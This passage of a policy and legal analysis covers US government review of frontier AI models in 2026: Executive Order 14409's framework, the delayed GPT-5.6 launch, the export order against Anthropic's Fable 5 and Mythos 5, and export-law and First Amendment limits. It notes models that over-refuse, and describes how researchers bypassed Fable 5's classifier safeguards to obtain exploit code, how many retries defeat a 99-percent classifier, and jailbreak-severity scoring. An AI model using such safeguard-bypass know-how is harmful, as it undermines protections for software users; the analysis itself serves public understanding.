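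The NSA director makes the determination after consulting other officials. The phrase "such a determination" could mean just the choice of the threshold, but WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm publication, reads it as the power to decide whether a particular model qualifies. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to learn the threshold or its own model's score, and the order provides no appeal. The threshold also concerns what a model can do, and the clause does not exempt models that have good safeguards.

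The rest of the process is a voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design with developers. Under clause (b)(i), a developer can first ask whether a model still in development is likely to be covered. A timely answer would help a company plan its launch, but the order sets no deadline for one.

Under clause (b)(ii), developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The public may wait longer, and the order does not limit how long.

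The clause requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider leaks. It does not define "access", which could mean the weights, a hosted version or a version without safeguards. It also does not specify what happens if the testers find something alarming on day 29. Officials have no stated power to extend the period, or any stated duty to tell the developer that they have finished.

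Under clause (b)(iii), the developer and the government together choose which organisations get early access, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order helps explain why, as it tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, including covered models, and creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. If the most capable model goes first to people who maintain important software, they can fix flaws before attackers use an equally good model to find them.

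The same clause gives officials a say in who a company's first customers are. A bank that gets the model a month before its rivals gains a business advantage as well as better security. The order has no published criteria for deciding which bank gets it first.

Clause (c) says that nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, so the clause does not rule out such a requirement under those laws. Section 5 also rules out any enforceable right against the government, so a developer could not go to court based on clause (c) alone. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used one of those existing powers, export control, against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and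 Mythos 5.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI, the next company to launch a frontier model, released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the export order. It had planned to open the model to everyone that day. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," the company wrote. It had also told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and promised to work with officials towards general release as fast as possible.

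According to the same article, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The report came 12 days after the limited launch.

The episode resembled the order's framework, with early access for officials and a list of partners known to the government, but the agencies had not finished designing that framework. Nobody published a finding that GPT-5.6 was a covered frontier model. Officials did not explain what they had wanted to check, or whether OpenAI changed anything before they were satisfied. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay gave the partners time to make useful repairs or achieved nothing.

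The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the limited launch. It complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. This was probably true in late June, five weeks before the framework was due. The complaint is more serious than one about the length of the wait, because a company can plan around a fixed delay of 12 days but not around a request that may come just before a launch and has no end date.

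### A finished framework that the public cannot read

The administration met its August deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed to reporters that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials discussed it with AI companies the next day. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the White House did not publish the framework itself, although it is unclassified.

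Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, had just written to the administration asking it to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they warned that if a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American models, customers at home and abroad might turn to Chinese ones. They also thought American developers might overcorrect to stay out of trouble, citing a model that refused so many requests that it was of little use for investigating break-ins. MeriTalk reports that they wanted a framework written into law.

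The letter's warning about Chinese models is hard to test. OpenAI probably lost few foreign customers because of a 12-day delay. A hospital or ministry choosing a model to build on for years might reasonably worry more about suddenly losing access, but the letter includes no example of a buyer that switched.

Smaller companies also objected to how the White House shared the framework. In August it showed the framework to selected technology companies, and Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. On 9 September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the President to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) welcomes his efforts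 on AI but argues that rules for government review "must be public".

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, asked several agencies for the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. The request also covered the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). To get the records, the group sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, and the White House science office on 1 September. In its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to order faster handling of the requests.

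The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government later declined to produce the key documents. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal in a letter, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has fair reasons to keep part of the system secret. A developer that knew the exact test tasks could train a model to do badly on them, and a published threshold might reveal which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Neither reason applies to the review procedure. A company needs to know how long a review can last, who makes the decision and how to object, and publishing those rules would reveal almost nothing to an attacker. The State Department did print its 1992 terms for 40-bit software in a newsletter.

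### Limits on CAISI

While the NSA's role grew, the administration restricted CAISI, the agency that had been publishing test results. Citing unnamed sources, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order ("White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", 9 June 2026; summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). CAISI could still test models and share results inside the government. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI already did.

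The objections came from both parties. In the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He pointed to its studies of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one from September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. A business choosing a model can use such a figure and is unlikely to find it in developers' advertising.

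CAISI was already weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and says UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took the section on the three new agreements off its website without explanation. CAISI had only a marginal role in the decisions to hold back GPT-5.6 and then clear it.

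Transformer also notes that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This probably reflects the difference in resources. CAISI may still have found some, because some of its work is classified and its reports were on hold from June.

By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had become less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, says its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research. An agency that reports to political staff can still run a sound test, but outsiders now have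 less reason to trust that a result won't be suppressed or changed if it shows that a favoured company's model is dangerous or a disfavoured company's model is safe.

### Which later models went through review

Developers released several stronger models in the autumn of 2026, but the government has not said publicly which of them it reviewed under the framework, how long each review took or which models it designated as covered. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know basic facts, including the range of models covered. He also asked whether a participating developer may still share its models with foreign governments, which could affect UK AISI's access.

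The 12 days for GPT-5.6 are therefore the only clear measurement, and they predate the framework. They can't show whether later reviews became routine and quick, or whether developers now settle the matter with officials before announcing a launch date, which would leave no visible delay. The high approval rates for encryption exports in the 1990s hid informal refusals in the same way.

### A useful channel or a licence in all but name

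Supporters of voluntary testing can point to flaws that were fixed after government testers found them. The companies had missed these flaws and, in at least one case, dismissed them. The companies also seem to want the testing, since OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in the same week that Trump signed his order. Developers kept their agreements after the president changed and the only reporting duty was repealed, which suggests that fear of the law was not their only reason for taking part. Giving defenders early access also makes sense, especially for a model like Mythos Preview that makes old flaws easier to exploit.

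The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the June 2026 export order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary "in name only". Adam Conner, who wrote the article, also wrote the October list of open questions. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is much friendlier to the technology industry, took a similar view as soon as Trump signed the executive order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the export controls on Anthropic as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that might reach other companies.

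The two accounts fit different parts of the record. Nothing suggests that officials used the agreements of 2024 and 2025 to delay a launch, and the best-documented fixes date from those years. The handling of GPT-5.6 looks much more like licensing, because OpenAI wanted to release the model, officials asked it not to, and it waited until they agreed. OpenAI might have complied even without Anthropic's example, since it had its own reasons to avoid a dispute with the government or a damaging incident. It will be clear whether the testing is voluntary in practice only if a developer refuses such a request and releases its model anyway.

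If the system is a licence, it has unusually few procedural safeguards. Even the encryption rules that the appeals court faulted in *Bernstein* gave applicants a written category, a deadline for officials and an internal appeal. A developer asked to hold back a model in June 2026 had none of these. Because the system is called voluntary, companies don't need a formal permit, but officials also don't have to meet deadlines, give reasons or allow appeals, as a permit system would normally require.

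## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, two weeks before officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the Commerce Department ordered that no foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier, after the American and British governments had tested it. The company switched both models off for everyone that night, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July.

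### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that look for flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended on the extra safeguards.

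The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block the model from answering requests that look like dangerous hacking. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request within that margin. A more serious one gets it to carry out a particular harmful task, and a universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful tasks.

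In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had warned at launch that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

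The government's conclusions from its tests are less clear. Some people close to Anthropic told reporters that officials had approved the release, while others said only that officials had not objected. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quoted sources who said the government had told Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of Executive Order 14409. But the executive order was a week old and its framework was unfinished, so officials had no formal way to clear a model.

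### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

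On Friday, senior officials held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw the model. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico story, reports that Amodei defended the safeguards, asked for more time and information, and did not promise to withdraw it. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged, and that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without describing the threat.

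All these accounts are anonymous, and each favors the side that gave it. They agree that officials wanted the model taken down and that Anthropic did not take it down before the order. Officials said the company also refused to fix the problem, which its side denied. That is a separate question, because a company can work on a fix while still selling the product.

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

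### Why a ban on foreigners cut off Americans

The letter required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or giving any "foreign person" access. Because it covered deemed exports, it barred a French student in Chicago as well as one in Paris. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

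Anthropic therefore needed to know each user's nationality as well as location. Checking where users connected from, as the State Department had suggested for encryption downloads in the 1990s, would not have satisfied Lutnick's letter. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it could comply only by disabling the models for everyone.

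The ban also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) estimates that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born. Some of them are now US citizens, so the order would have barred a smaller share, but still enough to disrupt work on the models.

During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. This data might allow the company to keep a model running for Americans under a future order, but foreign customers would still lose access and everyone else would have to prove who they were.

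### What the bypass produced

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

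If these results are right, what the researchers had obtained added almost no risk. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could get the same help from a model that was still available, and the order could not affect a Chinese model.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and broadly agreed. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026). More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris wrote that they would stake their reputations on this "whatever the paper says", so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how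 serious the bypass was.

Anthropic's comparison shows that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but not that the same technique would have failed on harder flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos 5 could find. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, which would be a far more serious failure. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those abilities, and officials have not published a test that contradicts this.

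### The government's reasons

Lutnick's letter justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn. The letter gave no evidence of this risk.

Officials made a fuller case in public and to reporters. Anthropic itself had said that a model with these hacking skills was too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. Two days after the launch, outsiders reported bypassing the safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Amodei had called the problem minor and refused to fix it. Sacks complained that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic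 linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

This is a reasonable argument for a short pause. On 12 June nobody could be sure how far the bypass reached, and a few days without Fable 5 would have done little harm compared with a successful attack on a bank. The argument became weaker each day, as the government had more time to run its own tests.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said assessing models was CAISI's job. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said a letter imposing a licence requirement on one company did not need their approval.

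Worries about China probably contributed to the order. Herrera and Nolan summarise a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telephone company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

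An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when it discussed the bypass. But concern about Chinese access would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model went only to chosen partners and had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was a weak reason to withdraw it. Doubts about who the partners were would be a stronger reason, and they match the letter's wording about foreign military intelligence.

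The government had also seen directly what Mythos could do. A US official told the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found flaws in classified government systems during a test with intelligence agencies. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says* notes that the model found some flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them that quickly. Senator Mark Warner had gone further, saying the NSA's director told him Mythos "broke into" almost all the classified systems. The journalist who quoted Warner in *The Economist* later warned against reading this literally, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. The test is good evidence that the underlying model was dangerous in the wrong hands, but it did not measure Fable 5's safeguards.

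### Was it retaliation?

Critics suspected that the order was connected to an earlier dispute. In March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and HSF Kramer reported that the case was still ongoing in late June.

Sacks and a White House official both denied any connection with the export order, and no public document shows one. Officials did talk about the company in personal terms. "They screwed us," one said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). When Lutnick was asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, he replied, "We trust Anthropic," according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." His answer suggests that officials cared about the company's cooperation as well as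 the risk from its models.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Axios, 2026). Fable 5 remained under the full ban.

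On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. His letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing it and promises no notice, hearing or appeal.

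The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other techniques. When the classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to the weaker Opus 4.8. At a 1 percent failure rate, an attacker would have about a 50 percent chance of getting through at least once in 69 independent tries. This matters less if Anthropic is right that the few answers that get through lack the detail to help an attacker. Repeated attempts also give Anthropic more chances to notice the account through its monitoring.

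The change makes the classifier block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more.

CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing its results by then, so outsiders have only the company's summary. If the summary is accurate, it considerably weakens the case for the order, because Kessler named CAISI when asked who had assessed the risk, and CAISI thought highly of the safeguards the government had found inadequate. The safeguards could still have had a flaw, even if they were strong overall.

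Anthropic also promised that when a later model significantly advances capabilities that matter to national security, the company will give officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work alongside the testers. It did not say how many days early officials would get access. It promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, let officials test the fixes, and set aside computing power for government research.

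### A recall without a published standard

Pre-launch testing gave Anthropic little protection against government action. Officials had examined Fable 5 and its safeguards, but three days after the launch they in effect recalled it because of a kind of weakness the company had said was unavoidable. No published rule specified how serious a bypass had to be before the government would act.

The standard also seems to have changed during the dispute. Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible. Anthropic argued that such a standard would halt nearly every new model. The government eventually accepted a fix that blocks one technique almost all the time. An administration official told Axios that any model at "Mythos level or above" would have to go through the government, but a company cannot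 tell from that phrase whether its own model qualifies.

Anthropic proposed four measures of how severe a jailbreak is, and is developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
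| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

The June proposal did not say how to combine the scores or what total would justify withdrawing a model. The Amazon bypass shows why the weighting matters. On Anthropic's evidence, it would score low for capability gain and breadth. But Moussouris found the technique easy, and the press soon described it, so it would probably score high for discoverability and perhaps for ease of weaponisation. A simple average might make it look moderately serious even if it gave attackers nothing new.

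Who does the scoring also matters, because a developer has an interest in a low result. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, suggested that CAISI and the NSA should reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry, and judge its severity. This process might have settled the main factual dispute of June within days, since it would require the kind of comparison with weaker models that Anthropic made.

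### Who lost what

Customers lost Fable 5 for 18 days, though they could still use Anthropic's other models. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government, saying that its Canadian staff's loss of access had significantly harmed its business. Nobody has published a total for such losses. Lawyers at Spencer Fane now advise companies to write contracts that address the sudden removal of a model by government order, which ordinary clauses about service failures may not cover.

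Defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers could. Moussouris argued that this harmed security more than the bypass could have. She may be right, but there is no public count of the repairs the shutdown delayed or the attacks it prevented. UK AISI, an allied government body that had helped test Fable 5 before its release, also lost its access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow.

Claims about foreign buyers rest mostly on timing. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe two companies' announcements as responses to the order. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders, and Japan's Sakana offered "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The advertising may well have been a response, but a frontier model takes much longer than a day to train. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight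 models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, so the figures cannot show its effect.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the shutdown strengthened the case in Europe for home-grown models because it proved that allies could lose access to an American one overnight. Allies did lose access, but it is not known whether many buyers have switched as a result.

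## Whether export law and the First Amendment allow review of AI models

In a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick assumed that his department could license an AI model and that a foreigner who typed a question into one was receiving an export. No court had accepted either assumption. If both are right, the government can already force developers to submit frontier models for review. Otherwise, it needs their consent or a new law.

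### The power to make one company get a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the President broad power over exports of dual-use products. Unlike earlier export laws, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Under the Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can publish a rule for everyone or privately send one company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence and takes effect at once.

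BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a broader rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national worldwide.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some basis for that concern. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and it is hard to see how it covers a Canadian programmer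 writing legal software. The government could reply that spies lie about who they are, so only a worldwide rule would stop them.

The other ground was the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies. As published by FindLaw, it allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", but only for technology that officials have identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Fable 5 was only three days old and the order had not gone through interagency review, so Commerce would have to show that officials had already identified a broader category that included the models.

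A company has few ways to challenge such a letter in court. The U.S. Code exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to sue federal agencies, so a company can't use it to argue that BIS ignored the evidence or acted arbitrarily. It can still argue that BIS exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

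Someone who uses a hosted model receives text but not the weights. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". It also covers deemed exports, which require a "release" of technology or source code. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one in speech or writing.

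A French student using Fable 5 in Chicago sees neither its code nor its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the student's conversation as a release of the model, and notes that BIS has said potential access to technology does not count as a release.

For years, BIS took a similar position on users abroad. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that the House thought BIS lacked the power. Legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt, but this one was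 still pending when Lutnick acted.

The government's best argument is about the model's answers, which do cross the border. Export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, a reading Rozenshtein finds arguable. That reading would justify controlling those instructions, but not the model's help with a school essay. To ban all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed in June. Lutnick's letter also named the models, not particular kinds of answer.

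Officials could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* replies that the deemed-export rule exempts compiled programs, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them. That comparison helps only users inside the United States, because sending a compiled program abroad is an ordinary export. But a foreign laboratory that distils a model receives answers and builds the copy itself. Distillation is a better reason to block suspicious bulk users than to cut off everyone.

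The case for controlling model weights is much stronger. Copying weights to a server in another country sends the model itself abroad, and Rozenshtein considers weights the best fit for existing export powers. A control on weights could also apply to Anthropic's foreign engineers in California, but not to its ordinary customers.

Developers of open-weight models have a separate defence, because BIS's *Part 734* generally excludes from export controls software and technology that anyone can get and freely pass on, including by downloading it from a public website. *Harvard Law Review* suggests that Anthropic might use this exclusion too. That seems doubtful, since Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 but never let the public copy it. BIS could also narrow the exclusion, as it already has for some published encryption software and, since 2020, for files ready for printing a gun. The regulation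 also keeps the distinction Philip Karn challenged between code printed in a book and code on a disk.

Sanctions law covers services as well as exports, and the Treasury already uses it to ban certain cloud services to Russia. But the emergency-powers statute behind most sanctions bars controls on "informational materials", which could include a model's answers.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

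In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS issued a rule that explicitly placed some model weights under export control. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule covered certain advanced models whose developers had not published the weights. It exempted any model trained with less computing than the most advanced open-weight model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The threshold would therefore rise whenever someone published the weights of a model trained with more computing.

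*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two approaches to export control. A government can control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already get, or it can control any model that has a sensitive ability. The 2025 rule was a rough attempt to measure what a model added. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second, stricter approach, because a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late. Lutnick's letter did not commit the government to either approach.

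Companies had 120 days to comply. On 13 May 2025, just before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the rule as unenforced but not repealed. Lutnick did not rely on it a year later, and it would have helped him only with the weights, because it did not cover the use of a hosted model.

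Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use a temporary category for newly controlled items to publish the technical features that make a model dangerous. Other developers could then tell in advance whether their models needed a licence, but this would not settle whether hosted access is an export.

### Code, weights, outputs and access as speech

Even if export law covers a model, the First Amendment may limit officials' power to restrict it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, but not the weights. Both want the government to be able to restrict dangerous AI, so they have little reason to exaggerate the constitutional obstacles.

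Training code has the best claim to First Amendment protection. People write it in ordinary programming languages, teach it in courses and discuss it with colleagues, much as Daniel Bernstein did with his cipher. But companies write most frontier training code to build a product and keep it secret, so an export ban may not stop anyone who wanted to publish. Courts that protect code as speech have also let governments regulate what the code does.

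Model weights are harder to defend as speech. Mark and Scher argue that nobody uses trillions of numbers to communicate ideas to another person, and they compare weights to compiled programs. They read the Ninth Circuit's withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion as denying protection to such programs, although Judge Fletcher left that question open. The best reply is that a digital film is also a string of numbers nobody reads, and the law protects it because a machine turns it into pictures and sound. But unlike a director, who chooses what the audience will see, a model's developer doesn't choose most of its answers in advance. A researcher who publishes weights for colleagues to study probably has a better claim than a company that ships them as a product.

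**Outputs** are written in words, and readers have First Amendment rights too. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it. A person who uses a model to draft a pamphlet is also clearly engaging in speech. The main objection to protecting outputs is that a model may not mean anything by its words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect what people create with a model, but not the model as a speaker. Working attack code would be the hardest output to defend as speech, because officials could object to what it does rather than to any idea it expresses.

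**Access to a service** is the issue that matters most for the June order. EFF, which backed Bernstein's lawsuit, argues that restricting models raises the same concerns as restricting encryption, because people need good tools to express themselves. It accepts that real dangers may justify limited rules, but calls export controls "especially suspect" when officials impose them without clear standards. The 1990s cases only partly support this argument, because they concerned people who wanted to publish code, while a user of Fable 5 gets no code from the model's developer to read or share. Courts have also let governments regulate software that does a job for its user. In 2000, for example, a federal appeals court upheld registration rules for a company whose software told customers when to trade.

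The claim also depends on where a foreign national is, because the First Amendment protects a French student in Chicago but generally not one in Paris. Anthropic could argue that its own right to communicate with people abroad was at stake.

If a court finds that an AI model involves some protected speech, the outcome will depend heavily on what the government wants to control. A rule based on how well a model can break into computers would probably face the lenient test that courts used for encryption code, while a rule against discussing particular subjects would probably face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and a restriction no broader than necessary. Mark and Scher think a rule against helping people make biological weapons could pass even strict scrutiny. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent, let the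 government bar Americans from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to terrorist groups.

Banning publication of AI research would be harder still. The government would usually have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

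### The three *Freedman* safeguards

The June order had none of the three protections that *Freedman v. Maryland* requires when people need a permit to speak. The publicly known terms of the framework under Executive Order 14409 offer little more protection, though its full text is secret and may contain more.

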